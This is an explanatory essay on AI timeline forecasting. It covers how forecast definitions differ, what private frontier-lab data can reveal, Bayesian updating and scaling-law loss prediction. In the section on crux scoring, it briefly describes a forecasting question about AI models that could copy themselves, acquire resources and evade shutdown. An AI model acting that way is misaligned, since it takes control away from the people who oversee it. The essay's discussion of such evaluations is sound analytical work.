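# Which disputes about AI timelines private lab data can settle, and which it cannot

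## What a timeline forecast depends on, and what labs know first

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. Policymakers, investors and researchers use these forecasts to decide how urgently to act, but the forecasts differ by decades. Part of the disagreement may arise because frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have unreleased models, training results, internal research records and plans that the public cannot see. Some insiders expect very powerful AI within a few years. Outsiders have a good reason to adjust their own forecasts towards that view if it is based on private lab data, but a much weaker one if it is based on something else.

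In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave roughly 60% odds that by the end of 2028 an AI system will have built its own successor with no human involvement. OpenAI wants an AI researcher model by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by contrast, gives median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. The institute regularly polls a panel of both groups.

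### Different events under similar names

The 2050 figure uses a demanding definition. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. It must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Most of the panel must also agree that such a system exists, so slow recognition would make the date later.

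The 2050 date is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree on AGI before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. A forecaster who held all these medians would put the overall chance of agreement at about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% between 2050 and 2065.

Clark's event requires much less than the institute's milestone. One company could build a successor system in its own data centres without selling it to anyone, and the system could be expensive to run and unable to do accountancy. So someone can think Clark is probably right and still accept 2050 for the institute's milestone, but only if they believe something will delay the milestone's other requirements for two decades.

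A forecast's conditions can even put a harder milestone before an easier one. Sentinel, a forecasting team, gives a median of 2039 for superintelligence, meaning a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. That is earlier than the institute's date for AGI, which is a lower bar. The dates differ partly because different people made the two forecasts. But Sentinel also excluded every future in which governments or labs slow AI development or a catastrophe intervenes, and the institute's question doesn't exclude those futures.

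Other well-known forecasts use different definitions. FutureSearch, which tracks how individual forecasters change their minds, asks when AI could do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, and concedes that this stretches what some of those forecasters meant. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, criticises the definition on the prediction site Metaculus. Its robotics requirement may make the definition harder to meet than the ability to do remote jobs, but a model could also meet the definition and still be unable to do most of those jobs.

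Before anyone compares two dates, then, it helps to ask what would have to happen between today's models and each event. Six questions cover most of it:

1. How capable will the next models be, and how much capability will labs get from a given amount of training? The second part is training efficiency.
2. How much does AI speed up AI research? Research acceleration is the number of times faster that AI capabilities improve than they would without AI's help. If AI systems come to develop better AI systems, which then do the same with little or no human involvement, the process is recursive self-improvement.
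3. Do models that do well on tests also do well at open-ended work? This is work whose goal, method or standard of success nobody has fixed in advance and no program can check automatically.
4. How fast will firms, households and governments take the technology into ordinary use? Economists call this diffusion.
5. Will there be enough chips, electricity and data centres?
6. Will a new law, a collapse in funding or a safety failure stop or slow the work?

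Depending on the event being forecast, any of these can be a crux, a question whose answer would substantially change a person's forecast. Clark's successor depends heavily on the next models and on research acceleration, and to some degree on open-ended work, because a person or an AI has to decide which research is worth doing. It hardly depends on diffusion. The institute's AGI requires open-ended competence across every desk job in the economy and a product at a tolerable price, but most firms need not have adopted it. A forecast about unemployment or economic growth would also depend on diffusion. Chips, power and political shocks can delay all of these events.

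### The measures

Most arguments about the next models rely on a few measures. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Any single benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they get nearly everything right, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released.

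A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long a skilled human would need, and the model may take far less time. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series, mostly on software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about this series in the survey that produced the 2050 figure. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

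The result was still below the experts' year-end figure, but it covered most of the rise they expected, with more than seven months of the year left. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which reports on a survey from late 2025, found that benchmark results had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. That is a fair reason to distrust the panel on the next models, but a weaker reason to distrust its 2050 date, because the median expert already expects an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. The median forecasts therefore put about twenty years between an AI that reliably does a day's programming and one that meets the institute's definition of AGI. Much of the dispute with the insiders is about those twenty years, and an extra hour or two on METR's chart is little evidence that the gap will be shorter.

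Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model. A better model can come from more compute or from better methods, and an outsider who sees only the finished model has trouble telling which.

Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is less familiar. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Researchers then take text or code that they held out of training and look at the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

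log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(actual token, given the tokens before it).

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, reports models' loss on the company's internal code, where lower is better. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (geometric mean) that the models assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%. Those steps look small for such different models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote the piece, says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

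The measure also does not capture what a lab adds after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the figure barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from the later stages of training.

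### What the labs hold, and who sees it

The best public inventory of private lab data comes from the few outsiders to whom labs have given access. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and interviews with roughly 15 staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, adds to this list the company's private tests of AI research skill and its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most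 capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that those models write out before they answer.

Labs also know things that no survey captures well: their training methods, the faults staff find in models and how they fix them, and what they plan to train and release next.

Employees do not all see the same things, but unreleased models are probably the most widely seen. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in August its staff used an unreleased model it calls Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation, so many engineers must know at first hand what it can do. Pachocki describes colleagues at OpenAI watching solutions to open mathematical problems arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. Only whoever compiles a productivity survey sees everyone's answers. Training curves, compute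 budgets and release plans presumably reach fewer people, because a rival would learn most from them. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated to publish even its log-perplexity figures for that reason.

Even people who can see a lab's private data may be unsure what it shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

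Lab employees see private data only from their own company. OpenAI staff have no access to Anthropic's training results, and vice versa. Employees hear gossip about other labs, some of it good, but they can't see most of the evidence for a forecast about the whole field. METR's evaluators, who have looked inside four labs, may have a broader view in some respects than any lab employee.

### How far ahead an insider is

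The information lead is how much earlier an insider learns something than a well-informed outsider does. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated it in a 2026 post, *How useful is the information you get*. He compares having a job at a frontier lab, with all the private information that comes with it, to having a crystal ball that shows everything he would otherwise know n months from now. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful to him for making AI go well if n were 2.5. Lab employees he asked gave a similar figure, though he is not very sure of it and would like to see a proper survey.

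Shlegeris thinks the most valuable thing lab employees know about is safety practice: how labs train a model's character, what goes wrong when they do, and how the organisation reacts to bad news. He ranks knowledge of model capabilities second. Labs once held back important models for most of a year, but competition now pushes them to release soon after training and testing, so employees get little advance notice. He ranks algorithms and architecture last. Models whose trained weights anyone can download are not far behind the closed ones, which suggests to him that the labs have few big technical secrets. He concedes that developers probably trained many of these open models partly on the outputs of closed ones, so their algorithms may lag further than their scores suggest. Labs also keep some information from their own technical staff. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee's access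 closes more than half of the gap between what an outsider like him knows and what the chief executive knows.

Shlegeris's figure of a 2.5-month lead needs two adjustments before anyone applies it to timelines. The labs' lead over an ordinary reader of the news is longer, because Shlegeris talks to lab researchers all the time and hears rumours early. But he was valuing information for safety work, and the part he values most, how labs train models to behave, has little to do with when AGI arrives. By his own ranking, the lead on capabilities alone should be shorter than 2.5 months.

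The dates of recent disclosures fit that fairly well. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic described Model 2 in a public risk report on 14 August, and METR covered the other two in an assessment on 5 November. The public was at most about three months behind on the basic facts that these models existed and were better.

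Outsiders found it harder to see what the facts implied. The scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. But Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could argue for that view. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, while METR's estimate was near 2. Outsiders did have some warning, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier.

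With a lead of this size, the panel should catch up with the insiders within a few months, as the data became public or leaked, if private data alone explained the insiders' shorter timelines. Much of a twenty-year gap that lasts longer than that must come from differences in definitions, different readings of the same evidence, or questions on which the labs have no data. This reasoning does not cover information that never comes out, and the redactions at Anthropic show that there is some.

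### When labs hold models back

Shlegeris expects the lead to shrink for a while as competition speeds up releases, and then perhaps to grow a great deal. If one lab pulls ahead because its AI systems accelerate its research, it would be under less pressure to release its best model and could keep it for internal use. Less might get out through gossip, too. Labs may also sell finished applications that hide how the underlying model works. And if progress is faster, a two-month lead would cover more developments. Regulation could counteract some of this. California's SB-53 already requires companies to report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally, and a visible accident could lead to stricter rules.

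By November 2026 there were signs that labs were holding models back, with safety as a leading reason. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal for good or stop training new ones. Mills relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and people alarmed enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical of their colleagues. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company said how much stronger the unreleased models are.

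Evidence beyond those sources shows that stronger models exist. METR documented Anthropic's, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart that extends past the company's GPT-6.2 Astra to an unnamed internal model. The unnamed sources are the basis for the reported size of the gap and for the claim that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Mills also reports that the internal models have not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

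If the labs decided to keep their best systems to themselves, the two forecasts at the start of this section could diverge further and both still be correct. A successor built in secret would count towards Clark's forecast but not the institute's, because the institute's definition of AGI requires it to be commercially available.

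## How to test whether lab data bears on a question

Someone who has worked with an unreleased model for a month knows a good deal about that model. It doesn't follow that they know when AI will transform the economy, or even when an AI will build its own successor. Four checks help to work out how far private lab data should move a forecast on a particular question:

1. Does the lab produce or hold data on the question?
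2. Would the data look different if the timeline were short rather than long?
3. Is the link between what the lab measures and the crux stable?
4. Do outsiders already know it?

Labs have excellent data on some questions, partial data on many, and none on others. A lab has the pretraining loss of every model it trains and records of how its own staff use them. Nobody has data on how many hospitals will have rebuilt their procedures around AI by 2032. A lab can see what its customers ask its models to do and how often they come back, which is real evidence about adoption. But it learns little about the firms that never signed up, and a forecast of slow adoption is mostly about those firms.

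An impressive result is weak evidence for a short timeline if people with long timelines expected it too. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects models to do a day's programming reliably about twenty years before AGI. A better test is a result that this expert does not expect for a long time, such as a model that spends a month on a vaguely described project and produces work that a client would pay for.

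Lab measurements are usually a proxy for what the forecaster wants to know, and one can change without the other. *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*, a forum post on timeline disputes, proposes to test whether software alone can speed up AI by tracking how long large training runs take. If the fastest models trained in mid-2027 need a quarter of the time that equally large runs needed 18 months earlier, and chip manufacturing has not moved to a finer process, the post would count that as strong evidence that software is speeding up AI. A commenter objected that a lab could save the same amount of time by using a larger cluster of chips. Lab staff have an advantage here because they know how many chips each run used and can compare how much computation each model needed to reach a given level of performance. They have less of an advantage when nobody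 understands well how the measurement relates to the outcome of interest, as with log-perplexity and the particular abilities that appear at each level of it.

Private data is most useful when it would surprise a well-informed outsider. If an unreleased model improves on the last one by about as much as the public trend implied, the insider has only confirmed what the outsider already expected, a few months early. Insiders should therefore judge their information against a careful outsider's guess, because comparing it with the last public model will exaggerate its value.

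### From a lab result to a changed forecast

The likelihood ratio brings these checks together in one number. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, then gives

odds of a short timeline after the result = odds before × P(result if short) / P(result if long).

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the timeline is short, and then hears that a lab's new model has passed a difficult internal test. She thinks a pass was 80% likely if the timeline is short and 50% likely if it is long. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Her odds were 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, and they rise to about 0.69, which is a probability of 41%. The same sum in probabilities is

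(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.24 / 0.59 ≈ 0.41.

If the model had failed, the ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and she should have dropped to about 15%. Before hearing the result, she thought a pass was 59% likely. Weighted by their chances, the two possible forecasts average 30%, which is where she began. So she can't consistently expect the evidence to push her towards a short timeline. If she believes an employee who tells her to "just wait until you see the next model", she should raise her forecast now.

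An increase of eleven percentage points is modest for a result that many people would call impressive. Moving from 30% to 80% would take a likelihood ratio of more than 9. An insider whose private data moved them that far must think the data is about nine times as probable if timelines are short as if they are long. It's fair to ask them what kind of evidence they saw.

An unreliable link between the test and the question moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the test no longer measures anything relevant, perhaps because similar problems got into the training data, and that in this case a pass was 65% likely on either timeline. The two likelihoods become 72.5% and 57.5%, the ratio falls to 1.26, and the forecaster's probability ends up at 35% instead of 41%.

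Evidence she has already counted has a ratio of 1. She can easily overlook this when the same result reaches her by several routes. If three colleagues at one lab have all seen the same test, and she treats their reports as three separate pieces of evidence, she will go from 30% to 64%. If their reports add nothing beyond the one result, she should still be at 41%.

The likelihoods are judgements, and someone who already knows the result will be tempted to choose numbers that suit it. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down both likelihoods before they see the result. The calculation also assumes that the forecaster would have heard about a failure, but a lab that chooses what to disclose might not report one.

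### How much one answer can narrow a forecast

So far the forecaster has had only two timelines to choose between, but most real forecasts are a spread of dates. Lab data is useful to the extent that it narrows that spread. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose she wants to know when AI will have a large effect on the economy. She treats the wait as the sum of three periods: the time until models are capable enough (C), the further time until firms adopt them (D, for diffusion), and any delay from shocks such as a new law or a collapse in funding (S). Her uncertainty, as a standard deviation, is 2 years for C, 4 for D and 1.5 for S. If each period follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), its true value has about a two-thirds chance of falling within one standard deviation of her central estimate.

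When the three are independent, their squared standard deviations add up:

standard deviation of the total = √(2² + 4² + 1.5²) = √22.25 ≈ 4.7 years.

Now suppose a lab could show her exactly when models will be capable enough. The capability term disappears:

√(4² + 1.5²) = √18.25 ≈ 4.3 years.

No lab knows this much about capability, and even perfect knowledge of it would only shrink the range that she thinks has an 80% chance of containing the date from about 12 years to about 11.

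Things look different if capability and diffusion tend to move together. Better models may need less supervision, for example, so that an early arrival also means quick adoption. Write ρ for the correlation between the two, which runs from −1 to 1, and σ for each standard deviation. If shocks remain independent of both, then

standard deviation of the total = √(σC² + σD² + σS² + 2ρσCσD)

standard deviation after learning C = √((1 − ρ²)σD² + σS²).

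With a correlation of 0.5, her initial uncertainty is higher, at 5.5 years, because a delay in one period tends to come with a delay in the other. But knowing exactly when capability will arrive now reduces that uncertainty to 3.8 years. If she learns that capability will arrive a year earlier than she thought, she should also expect adoption to take a year less, so her forecast for the whole wait shortens by two years.

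The correlation could also be negative. Power stations, new regulations and staff training may take until the same date however good the models are, so a capability that arrives earlier would take longer to spread. With a correlation of −0.5 in this example, each year earlier that the capability arrives adds an expected year to diffusion. The two effects cancel, so knowing exactly when the capability will arrive would not improve this forecast at all.

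| What the forecaster assumes | Uncertainty before (years) | After learning exactly when models are capable (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and diffusion independent | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Correlation of −0.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Event that needs no diffusion | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The last row leaves out diffusion, and Jack Clark's forecast of an AI-built successor nearly does too. In that row, the same knowledge removes 40% of the uncertainty. How much weight to give an insider's forecast therefore depends on which event they are forecasting and how its parts are linked. Two people could agree about what a lab knows and still disagree about whether it matters, because one expects good models to speed up adoption and the other expects even good models to wait to be adopted.

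The formula for the total holds for any distributions with a finite spread. The formula for the uncertainty that remains after she learns C assumes that capability and diffusion are jointly normal, which makes that uncertainty the same whatever date she learns. Real delays are skewed, because adoption can't take negative time but could take several decades. The example is a fair guide to rough sizes, but its exact figures are too precise to use in a forecast.

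### An attempt to score cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure how much particular questions matter to a real dispute, though one about extinction risk rather than timelines. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Participants forecast the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

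*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of eleven people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with a good knowledge of AI, recruited partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

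The forecasts barely moved, with the median sceptic going from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. Some of that change had little to do with the project, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave policy responses to AI as the reason. In a survey afterwards, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so a simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

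The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all about whether an event would happen by 2030. The organisers chose 33 of them for ten-minute forecasts and four questions for about an hour of work each. For every question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated each participant's probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

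The researchers scored the questions in two ways. Value of information is how much learning the answer would change one person's forecast on average, weighted by how likely each answer is. A question about a shocking but very unlikely event therefore scores low. For example, two AI-caused disasters with rising death tolls would have raised the median sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%, but that sceptic gave them only about a 1 in 400 chance. Value of discrimination is how much closer two people's forecasts would be, on average, once both knew the answer. It is negative if the answer would push them apart. The researchers calculated it for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

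The best question for narrowing disagreement was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a controlled environment. Rosenberg and colleagues use the pair with the median score as an example, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% and the sceptic would hardly move, widening the gap from 22.7 points to about 30. If METR didn't find them, the concerned participant would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19. The pair's combined forecasts give a 22% chance that METR finds these abilities.

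On that basis, Rosenberg and colleagues expect a gap of 21.48 points once the question is answered, about 5% smaller than before. Calculating the gap from their published forecasts, which are rounded, gives 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.5%, so the result is only precise enough to say "about 5%". Nearly all of the expected reduction comes from the case in which METR finds nothing and the concerned participant becomes less concerned.

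Even evidence that most people would take seriously scores low on this sort of scale, so 5% is not negligible. The answer to one near-term question can be well worth having even if it leaves most of a long-range dispute unresolved. The researchers also compared each question's value of information with the value of learning outright whether the catastrophe happens. The median participant's own best question reached 5.3% of that maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. By the same measure, the internal test in the earlier example, which moves a forecaster from 30% to either 41% or 15%, scores about 7%.

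A lab would know the answers to some of the questions before anyone else. One asked whether, by 2030, the computation needed to match the best performance on a leading benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a single month. Both groups tended to read such a fall as a sign that AI could improve itself. The question had the second-highest raw score for bringing the groups together, but it would have closed only 1.4% of the gap for the median pair. A question about AI solving novel mathematical problems was expected to push the groups slightly apart. The median sceptic would have raised their forecast from 0.10% to 0.12% on learning that it had happened. OpenAI's models have since begun to solve open problems in mathematics, but these forecasts give little reason to think that the news has resolved any of the groups' disagreement.

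The 5% figure doesn't transfer to timelines. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, so they largely agreed on whether powerful AI would come this century. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The median concerned participant said AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. Evidence from before 2030 should do more to settle a dispute about 2028 or 2035 than one about the more distant future, because less can happen in between. The study was also small, and it didn't cover how people would respond to several surprises at once, which is closer to what someone inside a lab might see.

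A question can be a crux in one dispute and useless in another. For the median person in each group, learning whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 had no value. Many participants didn't see growth as clearly connected to extinction, and some pointed out that the country had grown that fast before without AI. The same figure would matter in a dispute about when AI will transform the economy, though researchers would still need a way to separate AI's contribution from an ordinary boom.

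### Published lists of indicators

Several writers have listed signs that would distinguish fast timelines from slow ones. Newman (2025), in *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, gives five requirements for a fast timeline: sustained progress in reasoning, successful deployment of AI agents, the ability to handle tasks that don't come neatly packaged, rapid growth in computing infrastructure, and several major technical breakthroughs. He sets a high bar for AGI, which must replace humans cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity, including any jobs that people invent later. Even in his fast scenario, he thought it unlikely before 2028 without several unexpected breakthroughs. The post also appeared under the title *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*

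*Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* covers some of the same topics but attaches a number and a date to each question. One way to compare the two lists is to ask who would see each sign first.

| Question | Test in *Five Hinge‑Questions* | Nearest requirement in Newman | Would a lab know first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is investment in hardware still growing exponentially? | Nvidia's data-centre revenue and big firms' AI spending double in a year by the end of 2026 | Rapid growth in computing infrastructure | Only its own plans; companies publish the totals |
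| Can software alone speed up progress? | Training time for runs of equal size falls to a quarter in 18 months | Progress in reasoning; major breakthroughs | Yes |
| Does computing power turn into economic value? | Yearly revenue per H100, an Nvidia chip, passes $100,000 by the end of 2027, from about $10,000 | Agents in successful use; messy tasks | Partly, from its own sales and usage |
| Is it enough to automate half of the economy's essential tasks? | A G7 country's output per person grows 6% a year for three years before general-purpose robots are common | None | No |
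| Will safety concerns, rules and shortages slow things down? | A top-three lab publicly delays a model by at least six months for safety reasons by January 2028 | None; the slow scenario leaves out deliberate pauses | Yes for its own delays, no for laws |

Newman's requirements are closer to what lab staff can observe, but harder to score. He concedes that he never defined a breakthrough and only guessed at how often one occurs. His progress-in-reasoning indicator also does poorly on the second check, because reasoning models keep improving on benchmarks in his slow scenario too. A lab employee would expect to see another record score in either scenario. The scenarios differ more sharply in whether models also improve on problems without clear-cut answers, so an employee who has watched a model work on such problems for weeks could report something more useful.

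The tests in the hinge list are easier to score, but several are weak for other reasons. Three years of 6% growth would confirm that AI had transformed an economy, but too late for a forecast to be useful. It is unclear how revenue per H100 relates to the question it is meant to test, and one commenter asked whether the $10,000 starting figure was an average across all AI or what one additional chip would earn. Evidence can also go out of date. The post leaned towards longer timelines partly because no language model had yet produced a new mathematical result, but at least one has since done so.

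The post's rule for adding up the answers doesn't work. It gives a median forecast between 2026 and 2029 to anyone who answers three of the five questions optimistically, and a date past 2040 to anyone who answers two pessimistically. Someone who answers three optimistically and two pessimistically gets both dates. Counting also treats the answers as independent, though the post explains that they aren't. If hardware and algorithms keep improving at their old pace, self-improvement through software becomes more plausible, which makes useful agents and rapid growth more likely. A strict enough law could cancel all of these effects. Three optimistic answers that depend on the same hardware trend are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and one pessimistic answer about regulation may outweigh them.

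## Judging the next models and the efficiency of training

Lab staff have their best evidence about the next models. They run the experiments themselves, can write down a numerical forecast before an expensive training run begins, and learn within months whether it was right. Outsiders usually see neither the experiments nor the forecast.

### Predicting the loss of a model that doesn't exist yet

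A big pretraining run is too expensive to start on a hunch. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 occupied 16,000 Nvidia chips for 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Labs therefore try out their methods on small models first. They begin with a recipe, which covers the model's architecture, the mix of training data and the rules for scaling both up. Staff use the recipe to train a series of small models, each with perhaps ten times the compute of the one before, and measure every model's loss on the same held-out text. The points usually fall close to a smooth curve, a power law with a floor:

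L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain however much compute the lab used, because no model can predict text perfectly. The lab picks the values of E, a and b that best fit its small runs, then plugs in the compute of the planned run to predict that run's loss.

Here is an invented example, with compute in multiples of the smallest run:

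| Compute | Loss | Fall from the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | |
| 10 | 1.300 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 1.140 | 0.160 |
| 1,000 | 1.012 | 0.128 |

Each fall in the loss is 80% of the one before. If that continues, the next three tenfold increases in compute will lower the loss by 0.102, 0.082 and 0.066, so a run with a million units of compute should finish at about 0.762. (The curve has E = 0.5, a = 1 and b ≈ 0.097.) A small error in the percentage changes the forecast only slightly. If each further fall were 78% of the last one instead of 80%, the run would finish at 0.774.

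OpenAI did this for GPT-4. Its 2023 technical report describes a curve of the same form, which staff fitted to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast soon after GPT-4's training began, and it came very close to the model's final loss on the company's internal code. They also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. On one test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

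The method can fail if a training recipe that works on small models becomes unstable in a large one, or if the lab runs short of good data. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments and admits the results sometimes surprise the company.

### Measuring training efficiency

The same small runs show whether a new recipe is better than the old one. Suppose a researcher trains a model with a new recipe on 1,000 units of compute and gets a loss of 0.948, where the old recipe got 1.012. On the old curve, a loss of 0.948 takes about 4,000 units. The new recipe is therefore about four times as efficient:

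efficiency gain = compute the old recipe needs for a given loss / compute the new recipe needs for it

If the advantage holds at full size, the million-unit run will finish at about 0.729 instead of 0.762. It may not hold, since some changes help small models but do little for large ones. The researcher would want to repeat the comparison at several sizes to check that the ratio stays near four.

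An outsider can't do any of this without knowing how much compute went into each model. That is why Raschka, who welcomed OpenAI's chart of its models' losses, would like the horizontal axis to show training compute instead of dates. An OpenAI employee with access to the compute records could quickly redraw the chart that way and learn how much of its progress the company could repeat without buying more chips.

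Companies sometimes publish claims about efficiency. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports Microsoft's claim that its model's pretraining was 4 to 12 times as efficient as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese model. The range is wide and Microsoft chose the comparison, but a claim like this is more useful for judging future models than another benchmark record would be.

### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

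The best public look at this kind of data is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki gives the loss of the company's models and matches it to their abilities. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test data as a fixed snapshot of company code. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of a chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, and that led OpenAI to build its reasoning models. The large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce important results on open problems.

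The loss fell unevenly. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, after almost three years of little change, and that the loss fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. An unnamed internal model has an even lower loss. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to work done by AI itself.

This is good evidence against the view that pretraining had no room left to improve. It would have been more useful to forecasters a year earlier, when that view was popular and the chart was still flat. Any OpenAI staff who had already seen promising small runs would have had reason to expect the fall, while outsiders had to rely on arguments about chips and budgets.

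### From a loss to an ability

Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and he says OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. He has perhaps the best view of these numbers in the world, yet he can roughly predict a future model's loss on code but not its capabilities.

It is hard to infer a model's abilities from its loss, partly because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. Take a program of 1,000 tokens in which one token is crucial. A weak model gives the right token there a 1% chance and a better model gives it 50%. If they do equally well everywhere else, their log-perplexities on the program differ by ln(50)/1,000, or about 0.004. Yet the better model is 50 times as likely to get the crucial step right. A small fall in the loss could therefore reflect a new ability, or just slightly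 better guesses about variable names.

PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Lower loss may not make a model more useful either. In *AI #197* (December 2026), Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness, and he kept using mostly Claude Opus 5.5. This is one heavy user's opinion, but Astra had the lowest loss of any model OpenAI had released.

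He also asks how much of the link between loss and mathematical ability is causal. Everything about these models was improving at once, so any measure that changed steadily over time would have correlated with the breakthroughs. OpenAI could test this internally by comparing models with similar loss but different later training, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

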